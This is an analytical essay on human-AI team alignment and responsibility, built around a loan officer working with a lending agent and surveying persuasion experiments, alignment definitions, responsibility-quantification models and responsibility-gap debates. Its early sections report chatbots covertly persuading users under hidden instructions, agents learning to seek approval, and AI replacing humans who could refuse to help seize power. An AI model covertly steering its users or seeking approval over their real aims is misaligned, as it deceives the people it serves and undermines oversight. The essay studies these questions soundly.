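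This is partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw it mentioned. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject saw more arguments but were no more persuaded. Passing remarks seem to be much less persuasive than sustained arguments. People also noticed, and they rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli asks why the effects measured in studies haven't appeared outside them. Velez and colleagues supply a large part of the answer.

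The lending desk falls between these two experiments. The officer didn't come for a debate, but the agent writes to her about creditworthiness on every file, so it has regular opportunities to influence her. A smaller test in the same project is closer to her situation. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to present it favourably to some of them. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. The officer may also resist the agent less than she would resist a colleague. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people argued back less when they believed their partner was an AI, because they saw no point in trying to change its mind. As a result, they were persuaded more.

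Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors can look for it by sending the same prompts over time and comparing the answers. The bank could also keep a fixed set of old files and have the officer judge them twice a year without the agent. If she refuses freelancers she used to approve, something has changed her mind.

Neither check can show whether the change was for the worse, because she may have learned from the agent that freelancers default more often. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the political communication researcher Felix Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, the bank should look at what the agent told her and whether it was true. Asking her whether she felt misled would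 not be a substitute, because listeners were poor at detecting false claims.

### A user with other aims

The defiant officer wants to give friends loans above the bank's limit. She needs no persuading and understands what she is asking for. Before the bank had an agent, she might have needed a clerk to reword the files, and the clerk could have refused or told someone. An agent that does as she asks removes that obstacle.

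The same reasoning applies to much larger wrongs, such as seizing power illegally. That has usually required soldiers, officials and clerks to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. The evidence on whether AI could replace them is indirect, and it doesn't show that anyone has taken power with AI. Hackenburg and colleagues found in a fundraising experiment that an AI model raised more money per conversation than 18 professional canvassers, and they warn that wealthy organisations could use such systems in place of the persuaders they now employ. Companies that build the systems could go further by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

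The closest evidence on ordinary wrongdoing comes from the experiment with AI consultancies, but the client in that experiment asked only for business results. A model has a clearer reason to refuse when a user asks outright for something unlawful, but users can also disguise such requests.

An AI's obvious check on a human who misdirects the team is to refuse. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people have needed to seize power illegitimately, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic itself. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Sharma and colleagues excluded conversations with malicious users from their study because they think an AI should not empower someone's harmful objectives.

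The agent can refuse only if it recognises what the officer is doing. She can claim that her friend has a confidential inheritance, split the job into requests that look harmless, or use a different model for the part the agent won't do. The bank therefore also needs controls outside her reach, such as a log she can't edit and a second person who approves loans to anyone connected with staff. These controls don't help if the bank itself is dishonest, because it can tell the second person what to approve.

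### Values in unfamiliar conditions

A human-AI team could go wrong even if everyone is honest, the agent understands its instructions and nobody is trying to persuade anyone. The software engineer Wei Dai argued in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) that human values may not hold up in conditions unlike those that formed them. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs that differ from their training data or that someone has designed to fool them. Dai sees no reason to expect human value judgements to be immune to such failures.

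An AI that is trying to help could expose this weakness in several ways. It could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. It could offer options that some part of human motivation finds irresistible, as games and social media already do for some people. If it searches for whatever people will rate as a better world, it could find something that merely exploits a flaw in how they rate it. It could also produce a moral argument in good faith that is very convincing but wrong.

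The officer formed her sense of fairness by reading one file at a time. Suppose the agent now lets her set a single rule for 100,000 applicants, and suggests lowering the score of anyone whose friends have missed payments. The rule predicts defaults well. She may think it prudent when the agent says it uses all the relevant evidence, but unjust when the agent describes a nurse who is refused because of her brother's debts. Her values are the same in both cases, but her judgment of the rule changes with the description.

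This is the least tested of the problems here. Dai's case rests on an analogy with machine learning, but people may be less vulnerable than trained models because they can notice that they are confused and decide to wait. But the persuasion experiments found that people have trouble detecting false factual claims, and they are probably not much better at detecting bad moral arguments.

The bank could put the same proposal to several officers in different words, leave a month between their answers, and try the rule on a few hundred reversible decisions first. If the answers change with the wording, the bank has reason not to rely on them yet. It learns less if they agree, because people who share an upbringing and an employer can make the same mistake, and a situation nobody has faced before has no set of correct answers to check against.

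### Whether "alignment" should include the human

Whether these failures count as misalignment depends on the definition. Christiano considers an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do", even if it fails. For example, an AI that buys apples because it believes H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Christiano later used the more specific name "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

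In their 2024 review, Shen and colleagues object that research built on this kind of view treats alignment as static and one-way. Their "bidirectional" alignment adds a second process, "aligning humans to AI", which covers how people come to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI systems. They include people an AI affects as well as its users. They take human values as the goal, rather than instructions or preferences, partly because people can prefer things that harm them.

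| Failure | Is the AI misaligned on the narrow definition? | How the bidirectional definition treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended permission | No, if it honestly misread her | As a problem in how people specify what they want |
| Rewarded agreement | Yes, if it seeks approval instead of what she wants | As a problem in the feedback people give |
| Changed beliefs | Only if it works against her wishes | As a harmful human adaptation |
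| Conflicting aims | No, if the officer is the operator | As a conflict over whose values count |
| Unreliable values | No | As part of how human values change over time |

The narrow definition still covers some problems on the human side. An agent that has learned to pursue the officer's approval is no longer trying to do what she wants, unless she wants it to seek her approval. When the officer's aims conflict with the bank's, whether the agent is aligned depends largely on who its operator is. An agent that helps the officer defy the bank is aligned with her but misaligned with the bank.

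Christiano chose the narrow meaning because he thought the broader one included problems that are much less urgent and probably need quite different techniques. The narrow meaning has the advantage that when an agent is misaligned, its developer knows to look for a fault in what the agent is trying to do, which training the officer won't fix. The drawback is that a bank could put a corrupt officer in charge of an aligned agent and still truthfully describe the agent as aligned. Christiano calls broader definitions defensible, and his own doesn't imply that an aligned AI is enough for a good outcome.

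The bidirectional definition makes it harder to overlook the officer, and it covers changes that a test on one day would miss. But it is less useful for deciding what to repair, since a fault could lie in the model, the officer's habits or the bank's policy. The phrase "aligning humans to AI" is also unfortunate. Shen and colleagues include people's ability to criticise AI, but a manager could use the same phrase to describe training officers to stop objecting. An officer who has come to accept the agent's misreading of freelancers' income has adapted to the agent in a way that makes the team worse.

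It is more useful to keep both senses of alignment and label them separately. "Intent alignment" applies to the agent, while "team alignment" refers to whether the officer and agent together serve the bank within their duties to applicants. A developer can then be responsible for intent alignment without anyone mistaking it for team alignment.

### Who may correct the human

If team alignment includes the officer, someone must be entitled to say that she is wrong. A broad definition of alignment can hide this problem by making it sound technical. Shen and colleagues recognise that groups hold conflicting values and suggest combining their views fairly, but someone still has to choose which groups to include and how to combine them.

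If an instruction is vague, the officer is the right person to clarify it, because the question is what she meant. The agent should show her how it has read the instruction and let her change it. If she departs from the bank's lending policy, her manager has the standing to correct her, as with any employee, but only about her work, not her politics or private morals. If the bank itself wants something unlawful, a regulator or a court can overrule it, and an applicant needs a way to bring the case to them.

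The agent has a weaker claim than any of these. It can give reasons, point out a contradiction, decline to take part or use a reporting channel that the bank has set up, but it shouldn't covertly steer her towards better values. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, however good its intentions. They compare this to medicine, where the doctor knows more and controls the treatment, and the profession responds with ethical training and respect for the patient's autonomy. The comparison fits a private user better than the officer, whose decisions mainly affect other people. But covert steering would be wrong in her case too, because neither she nor the bank could inspect the agent's reasons, and its values might be the ones at fault.

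None of these authorities has special insight into unfamiliar moral questions. A regulator can tell the bank whether scoring people by their friends' debts is legal, but lawmakers may never have considered the practice. In that case, the bank's best course is to tell applicants about the rule before using it, let them challenge it, and avoid any version the bank couldn't later undo.

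## How much of the outcome the human causes

Suppose the bank refuses a sound applicant after the agent recommended refusal and the officer accepted the recommendation. Both contributed to the mistake. Each member's causal responsibility is the extent to which their own contribution determined the outcome. It differs from role responsibility, which is the set of duties the bank assigns to each member, and someone with a large role can have little causal responsibility. Whether causing a harm makes someone blameworthy is a separate question.

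### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, quantify the human's contribution using information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and messages. Their measure depends on how well an observer who sees only the machine's output could predict the team's decisions. The human has added nothing if the observer would always be right, and the decisions come entirely from her if the output wouldn't help the observer at all.

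The model measures this with entropy, which is the average uncertainty about a result before anyone learns it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that a result with two possibilities can have. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, heads carries little surprise (0.15 bits) and tails a lot (3.32 bits), and the entropy is the average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs:

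0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits.

If Z is the outcome and Y is the machine's output, the human share is

H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

The denominator is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the machine's output.

Suppose the bank's model recommends approving half of all applications, and an officer departs from its recommendation at random on 10% of files. She still approves half overall, so the total uncertainty about her decision is 1 bit. An observer who knows the recommendation can predict her decision 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Her share is therefore 0.47. If she departs from the recommendation on 2% of files, her share is 0.14.

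Her share depends on how varied the machine's output is, as well as on the percentage of decisions she changes. If the model approved 90% of applications and she still departed from it at random on 10%, her share would be 0.69, because there would be less uncertainty overall and her departures would account for a larger part of it.

### A veto that rarely matters

Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system that finds objects, classifies each as a target or not, and attacks the targets. A human operator has final authority and can veto any attack or order one against the machine's recommendation. The operator and the machine use different, imperfect evidence. Douer and Meyer assume that the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is.

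The measure of how well the operator or the machine discriminates is the gap between its average reading for targets and its average reading for other objects, in standard deviations. When the machine discriminates more than twice as well as the operator, the operator's share of the outcome falls below 20%. When it discriminates more than three times as well, the share is close to zero. If the two are equally good, the operator's share is about 40–60% when both discriminate well and 60–80% when both discriminate poorly, since a poor machine gives the operator little reason to change a decision.

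The share also depends on how the designer and the operator weigh errors. A designer might worry most about missed targets, and an operator about killing civilians. In the case where the machine discriminates three times as well as the operator, a large difference in priorities raises the operator's share from under 10% to 40–50%, because the machine's advice is still well informed but reflects the designer's priorities. Likewise, a loan officer who worries most about unfair refusals has good reason to depart often from a model the bank has tuned to avoid defaults, even if it predicts repayment better than she does.

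Levels 5 and 6 of the automation scale receive the same score in this model. At level 5 an attack waits for the operator's approval, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator stops it, but in the model the operator makes the same choice either way. This holds only if the operator never runs out of time or attention, and the evidence on human supervision gives little reason to expect that.

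The human's share can reach zero in a real control room. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an Israeli dairy where an operator presses a button to flush a milk tank with detergent after a sensor reports that the tank is empty. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors wrongly reports a tank as empty. Flushing that tank ruins the remaining milk, which costs about 5,040 shekels on average, while checking a tank that really is empty costs 750.

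The operators thought they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about 90% of the time. But 99.975% of the alerts are true, so even when an operator suspects a false alert, there is about a 99.8% chance that it is true. In that case, flushing has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, and checking about 748. The operator should therefore flush every time, so the computed human share of the outcome is zero. However, managers at the dairy held the operator fully responsible in a hypothetical case of this kind.

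### Computed, measured and felt shares

People may not behave like the rational operator. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested this with 60 students who played factory quality inspectors. The students used the height of a rectangle on a screen to judge whether an item was defective. Defective items tended to be taller, but the two ranges overlapped, more so for half of the students. A red or green light showed whether a machine had classified the item as defective. Each student worked with a weak machine and a strong one.

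In a second experiment, 30 other students did the harder version with two strong machines. One weighted errors the same way as the students' payoffs, while the other had a much lower threshold for calling an item defective. The researchers computed how much of the outcome a rational person would have caused, measured how much the students actually caused, and asked the students to rate their contribution from 1 to 7.

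| Student's task | Machine | Computed share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Strong, same error weights | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Strong, different error weights | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

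Across the six conditions, the correlation was 0.98 between computed and measured shares and 0.94 between measured shares and felt contributions. The averages therefore rise and fall together, but they can still differ in size. For students with the hard task and a strong machine that shared their priorities, the computed share was 12%, but the measured share was more than 40% in both experiments. These students overrated their own eyesight, and their larger share went with worse decisions than they would have made by copying the light.

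The students' sense of their own contribution also depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they actually contributed. So an officer who is impressed by the agent may underestimate how often she overrules it.

The pattern held in a third experiment, in which 30 students did the hard task while 30 others watched (Douer and Meyer, 2020, *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*). With the weak machine, the computed share was 69%, the measured share 81% and the felt contribution 4.5. With the strong machine, the figures were 12%, 49% and 2.5. The watchers saw less difference between the two conditions. In all three experiments, participants learned after every item whether they had been right. A loan officer may wait years to find out, so her share could be further from the rational one.

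### What the share leaves out

An officer who ignores the model and tosses a coin for each applicant has a share of 1, the highest possible. An officer who reads every file carefully but agrees with the model each time has a share of 0. So does one who reverses every recommendation, because her decisions can be predicted perfectly from the model's. An officer who refuses everybody gets no score, because there is no uncertainty about the outcome to divide between her and the model.

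The coin-toss result is a problem for one use Douer and Meyer propose for the formula, which is estimating how meaningful human control is. It isn't a mathematical error, because the formula isn't meant to measure skill. They reason that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility. But a bank required to show a minimum human share could do so with officers who clicked at random, and an officer who would have caught a bad recommendation, but never received one, would fall short of the minimum.

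A veto that the human reviewer never uses adds nothing to her share of the outcome, because entropy depends on what happens and how often. If the model approves half of applications and she overrules it once in 10,000 files, her share is about 0.0015. It would be the same even if that one file were a fraud large enough to ruin the bank.

Another approach looks at what someone could have prevented. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) proves that, on a standard definition of causation, a group's actions cause an outcome if and only if the group had a strategy that would have prevented it, provided everyone else followed their usual rules. In the paper's example, a driver and an automatic assistant control a car together, and the car crashes when the driver is distracted and the obstacle detector fails. The driver is one of the causes, because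 braking would have prevented the crash. Similarly, an officer who could have vetoed a bad loan is a cause of it, however predictable her approval was.

This approach still gives no credit for a veto held in reserve. If the detector works and the assistant brakes, the distracted driver is not a cause of the safe result. The bank has to test a reserve veto directly, for example by planting errors.

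The share also doesn't separate influence from agreement. Suppose half of all applicants are sound, and an officer judges them without looking at the model's recommendation. She and the model are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on 90.5% of files, so her share is about 0.45, even though the model influenced none of her decisions. To measure influence, the bank could show officers old files with some recommendations reversed at random and count how often their decisions changed.

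The human's measured share also depends on what counts as the machine's output. The full version of the formula includes the information the machine collected as well as its recommendation. Suppose an officer overrules the agent on 10% of files, always because of something she read in the documents it fetched. Her share could be 0.47 if only the recommendation counts as output. It falls to 0 when everything the agent gave her is included, because anyone who knew the file and her way of reading it could predict her decision. The lower figure reflects her dependence on the agent's choice of documents, but not the fact that she read them better than the agent did.

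The calculation assumes stable conditions too. An officer who overrules 18% of recommendations in the morning and 2% in the afternoon averages 10% if the two halves of the day are equally busy. Her share for the day is 0.47, but it is 0.68 in the morning and 0.14 in the afternoon. Douer and Meyer suggest restricting the calculation to stable periods or repeating it over time. In their experiments, they gave students 50 practice items with each machine and assessed the next 50. A bank may never get a stable period if the developer updates the agent every month.

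### Judging a single decision

The share is an average over many decisions, so it doesn't show how much an officer contributed to one refusal. Douer and Meyer (2023) offer two other measures for single decisions in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. They begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011. The bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. They ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that turns out to be right.

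The first measure is the human's share of the information behind the decision. It compares what a rational person would believe from all the evidence with what they would believe from only the machine's evidence or only their own. The second measure is how reasonable the choice was, given all the evidence.

In one worked example, a machine gives an alarm that, taken alone, implies a 72% chance of a real problem, while the operator's own observation implies a 1% chance. Combining the two gives 8%, which is much closer to the operator's figure, so the human share of the information is 79%. Ignoring the alarm has an expected value of 7.6 points and acting on it has an expected value of −8.4, so ignoring it scores 100% for reasonableness. The operator ignores the alarm, and the problem turns out to be real. The operator made the right choice but was unlucky.

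The reasonableness score has an advantage over the average share because it separates the quality of a decision from its result, but it depends on the units used for the payoffs. In another of their examples, the slightly worse of two options scores 78%. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten would reduce that score to about 9%, even though their relative sizes would stay the same. An investigator would have to choose a common unit before comparing scores between cases.

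### Rival accounts of one refused loan

Suppose an applicant has repaid an old debt, but the agent recommends refusal without fetching the letter that proves it. The officer accepts the recommendation. She would also have accepted one to approve, and she had the authority to overrule the agent.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set a member's degree of responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that member's act decisive. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates this with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so N is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch to make one supporter's vote decisive, so each supporter's degree is 1/6.

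At the lending desk, either a different recommendation from the agent or a different decision by the officer would have led the bank to make the loan, so each has a degree of 1. The degrees needn't add up to 1 because they are not shares. If the bank instead lent only when the agent and the officer had each approved independently, and both refused, neither could have changed the outcome alone. The other would also have had to approve, so N would be 1 and each would have a degree of 1/2.

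Douer and Meyer rejected this measure for their own purpose because it applies to a known set of acts and a known result, while a designer has to compare systems across many uncertain future cases. This limitation is not a problem for someone investigating a single refusal, because the acts and the result are already known.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a member should expect to have, given what that member knows. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, gives the example of a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the officer thought there was a 2% chance that the applicant was sound, her degree of blame for refusing a sound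 applicant is 0.02. An officer who never considers that a letter might be missing therefore has a low degree of blame, unless the bank bases the calculation on what she ought to have known.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, first assess the blameworthiness of the group as a whole, because people who could do little separately might have avoided a bad result by coordinating. They then divide that blameworthiness among the members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each member's share is the amount they add when they join the group, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

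Suppose the agent alone could have lowered the chance of a wrongful refusal by 60 percentage points, the officer alone by 30, and both together by 80. The agent adds 60 points if it joins first and 50 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 55 of the 80 points. The officer adds 30 or 20, for a share of 25. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees, these shares always add up to the group's total, which is useful for dividing a bill.

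But dividing a total can hide who could have prevented the mistake. In the refused loan, either member could have prevented it alone, so whoever joins first adds everything, and each receives half. Each also receives half under the rule that requires two approvals, where neither could have prevented the mistake alone and whoever joins second adds everything. Chockler and Halpern's measure does distinguish the two cases.

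Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that Shapley shares can assign more blame to members simply because they contribute more to the task. Their framework covers systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. They first measure the blameworthiness of the whole arrangement by how much it raises the probability of a wrong decision compared with people working alone, with a discount for any savings. If errors rose from 3% to 5%, blameworthiness would be 0.02 before the discount.

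Under the framework, a person is responsible for a single error if they would have made it working alone and the AI flagged the case. Otherwise, the AI and whoever designed the flagging system are responsible. Qi and colleagues judge the AI by what it should have taken into account, including the possible benefit of asking for help, so an AI that didn't ask is responsible even if asking would have changed nothing.

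Every file at the lending desk goes to the officer, so the refused loan counts as flagged. If she would have refused it without the agent, she is responsible. If she would have asked for the letter and approved the loan, the AI and the designer are responsible. This is strange because an officer who stopped asking for such letters when the agent arrived escapes responsibility, while one who never asked for them does not. The framework works better for cases that no person saw than for cases in which a person followed the agent's bad advice.

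| Account | Question it answers | Answer for the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Douer and Meyer, average share | How much of the variation in outcomes comes from the human? | None, because it needs many cases |
| Douer and Meyer, single event | How much of the information was the human's, and was the choice reasonable? | None of the information if she relied only on the agent's file; reasonable if that file supported refusal |
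| Chockler and Halpern | How close was each member's act to being decisive? | 1 for each |
| Friedenberg and Halpern | How should a group's blameworthiness be divided? | Half each |
| Qi and colleagues | Would a person alone have avoided the error, and did the AI ask for help? | The officer if she would have refused alone; otherwise the AI and the designer |

An officer who accepts every recommendation can therefore have an average share of 0 for the year and a degree of responsibility of 1 for this refusal. A bank can use the average share to judge whether its officers still affect its lending. The degree of responsibility matters more to the applicant, who needs to know whether the officer could have stopped the mistake.

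## Who is morally responsible

The bank refused the applicant because the agent never fetched the letter about his repaid debt. If he asks who is responsible, he could mean any of four things.

| Sense | What it concerns | The refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Role responsibility | The duties of each member of the team | The officer had to decide; the bank had told nobody to look for missing documents |
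| Causal responsibility | How far someone's contribution determined the outcome | A different act by either the agent or the officer would have produced a loan |
| Moral responsibility | Whether someone is a fitting target of blame or praise | Depends on what each person could have known and done |
| Liability | The legal duty to answer or pay for harm | May fall on the bank even if no employee was at fault |

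The answers can be different people. For example, a clerk at another company who forgot to record the repayment helped cause the refusal but had no role in the team.

*Owning Decisions* (2024), a paper about AI systems that advise people, distinguishes three kinds of moral responsibility. Accountability means being open to blame or sanctions, usually only if the person knew what she was doing and had control over it. Attributability concerns what an action expresses about the person who did it. The third kind is answerability, which Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, describes as a process of demanding reasons and justifications. He mentions people denied a bank loan by a machine-learning system, who may find that even its designers can't explain why. A loan officer who can tell an applicant only that the screen showed "Refuse" has given a poor answer,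 whether or not she deserves blame.

### The responsibility gap argument

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. With ordinary devices, the operating manual determines who is responsible, because it describes what the device will do and so gives the user control over it. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

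A machine that keeps learning has no fixed set of behaviours. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Such a machine also inevitably makes mistakes, because it learns by trial and error.

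The argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could control and foresee it.
2. The makers and users of learning machines can do neither.
3. The machine itself is not a fit target for blame.
4. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias argues for the first two steps but not the third, which *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) describes as a further assumption in the debate.

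Matthias raises two objections to having a person check the machine's work and take responsibility for it. The first, about a system that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, is that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available to check it. This doesn't apply to the bank, which has an officer for every file. The second is that supervision is impossible when the machine has better information than its operator or works too fast to follow. This largely applies to the bank, because the officer sees only the documents the agent selected.

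### Control over a risk

The first step is too strong if it requires control at the moment of the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but is responsible for the crash because of the earlier decision to drink. Defenders of the argument can accept this and require control at some earlier point, but they then have to show that nobody had control at that point either.

Himmelreich, who later defended committing in advance to an AI's decisions, argues that somebody usually had enough control to be responsible. In his example, a commander sends out an autonomous weapon that then bombs soldiers trying to surrender. The commander didn't control which targets it bombed but did control whether to create the risk. Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two victims at random. Nobody would excuse the killer on the grounds that he couldn't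 control which victim died.

The manager who introduced the lending agent is in a similar position. Suppose the bank's tests showed that the agent wrongly refuses 25 of every 1,000 applicants. If the bank handles 20,000 applications a year and officers accept every recommendation, the manager can expect about 500 wrongful refusals, without knowing which applicants they will affect.

Matthias dismissed this kind of foresight in a footnote, because a statistic about how often a machine performs well doesn't guarantee that it won't err. But responsibility doesn't require a guarantee. A surgeon who knows that 3% of patients die from an operation is responsible for recommending it, even without knowing whether the next patient will die.

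Himmelreich concludes that the commander is, strictly, responsible for taking the risk and not for the particular deaths. The commander has to answer for that decision, but deserves blame only if it was negligent, reckless or otherwise wrong. Similarly, if the bank tested the agent carefully and the agent wrongly refuses fewer people than the officers did alone, the manager may have a good answer and deserve no blame.

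The risk also has to be one the manager could have known about. A manager who relied on last year's test after an update doubled the agent's error rate has a poor excuse, because they could have repeated the test. So the second step holds only for errors that reasonable testing would have missed, which probably excludes a missing letter.

Tigard partly challenges the third step by proposing that designers build machines that can recognise a demand for an answer and respond to it. A lending agent like this could tell the applicant that it had found no proof of repayment, and he could send the letter. This would help him, but Tigard accepts that being truly answerable depends on human capacities. *Find the Gap* (2024) gives a reason to agree: machines lack the moral and emotional experience that makes people vulnerable to blame. The third step therefore looks sound for any kind of blame that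 its target is supposed to feel.

### When nobody is responsible

Suppose the bank did everything it reasonably could and the agent still made an unforeseeable mistake. There may then be nobody to blame, but this is a responsibility gap only if there is also a need for someone to be responsible. Kiener points out in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets either, and no one calls that a gap.

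Tigard denied in another paper that there is such a need. Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*: if we can trace the machine's conduct to a human, somebody is responsible, and if we can't, there is no fitting target and it is a mistake to demand one. This is right about blame, since the lack of a culprit is no reason to invent one. But the bank chose to replace a person who would have been responsible with an arrangement in which nobody is. The applicant can reasonably complain about that choice, even if he can't blame anyone for the refusal.

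The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps exist but thinks they need not be a problem. *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* replies that a gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. That may be true of the word "gap", but it doesn't show that every absence of responsibility is bad.

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are good. His case concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. People can pretend there is no conflict, accept the burden of deciding, or pass the decision to someone else, who then suffers in their place. A machine could decide without suffering, but this relieves people of the burden only if nobody later insists on holding them responsible for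 the decision.

Danaher considers an objection from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci that hospital managers who would be responsible for dividing a budget themselves are still responsible if they let a machine do it. He replies that handing over the decision can be blameless even when its result is painful, and that people shouldn't be blamed for tragic choices in the first place. The second point weakens his own case, because managers who would deserve no blame for deciding don't need a machine to escape it. The main benefit left is relief from distress and from other people's unfair accusations.

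Another objection is that companies will use machines to disguise their own part in a harm. Critics accused Facebook of this when it blamed the complexity of its software for offering advertisers antisemitic categories. Danaher accepts the danger. He would require people to discuss openly beforehand whether a choice is really tragic, and would set up insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm. He also accepts that programming a machine can force people to make their trade-offs explicit, and suggests that designers might sometimes prefer an opaque system to avoid this. At the bank, an opaque system would spare the staff some guilt, but that is a poor reason to deny applicants an explanation.

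The refused loan was not a tragic choice, because the letter existed and fetching it would have wronged nobody. Danaher's argument would better fit a hardship fund that can help only ten of forty equally needy families.

### Too many responsible people

Kiener thinks AI usually leaves too many people responsible. He starts from a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver called it bad luck and walked away, he would be disrespecting the child's parents. He owes them an account of what happened, even if it is only that he took proper care and it wasn't enough.

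Kiener concludes that people are answerable for a harm, even if they did nothing wrong, when they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. The developer who decided how the agent searches for documents, the tester who approved it, the manager who introduced it and the officer all meet this condition. Someone who built a backup credit check does not, even if that check would have refused the same loan, because it was never used.

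The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about the driver's judgement. Kiener argues that his own view best explains what the driver owes the parents, but accepts that this doesn't prove it. Others will object that people worried about a responsibility gap wanted someone to blame, and that an explanation is a poor substitute. Kiener responds by asking what blame would add once there is a fair practice of answering for harm, and notes that the answers people give may reveal someone who does deserve blame.

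When many people are answerable, the applicant can't question them all, and choosing a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that some of them could volunteer, which would give others permission to hold them answerable. The bank could go further and give one manager this duty before the agent handles any loans, so that the choice is no longer arbitrary. The manager would also need the power to get answers from the developer, because otherwise the manager would know no more than the applicant who came to complain.

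### Meaningful human control

Another approach is to prevent gaps when designing the system. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments adopted it before anyone had defined it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for such control, drawing on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may lack the information, options or mental capacity to make a difference.

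The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so its behaviour must change if the facts or the reasons do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with software that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A lending agent that refuses applicants with few documents could have a similar fault. It might often be right, because such applicants default more often, but it would not be responding to whether the particular applicant pays his debts.

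The bank can test for this. Suppose it prepares 200 pairs of files that differ only in whether they include proof that a debt was repaid, and the agent changes its recommendation as it should in 184 of them (92%). The agent seems to respond well to the proof when it is in the file, but in the refused loan, the agent never fetched it. If the bank repeats the test with letters that the agent has to request, the recommendation might be right for only 120 of 200 applicants who have repaid (60%). Tracking depends on what the agent looks for as well as how it responds to what it finds.

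The bank could fix this without changing the agent, by requiring former lenders to send proof of repayment automatically. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend the same strategy for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists, such as keeping the two in separate lanes.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do, including its possible effects, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's concern, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Neither the programmers nor the commander has both kinds of understanding, so there is a responsibility gap even though nobody meant any harm.

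The lending desk could fail in the same way. The developer knows the agent stops searching once it has enough documents to calculate a score, but assumes the bank checks for missing ones. The officer knows she will have to answer for the decision, but believes the file is complete. To satisfy the condition, the bank could teach her how the agent searches, or make someone who already knows this responsible for the agent's use.

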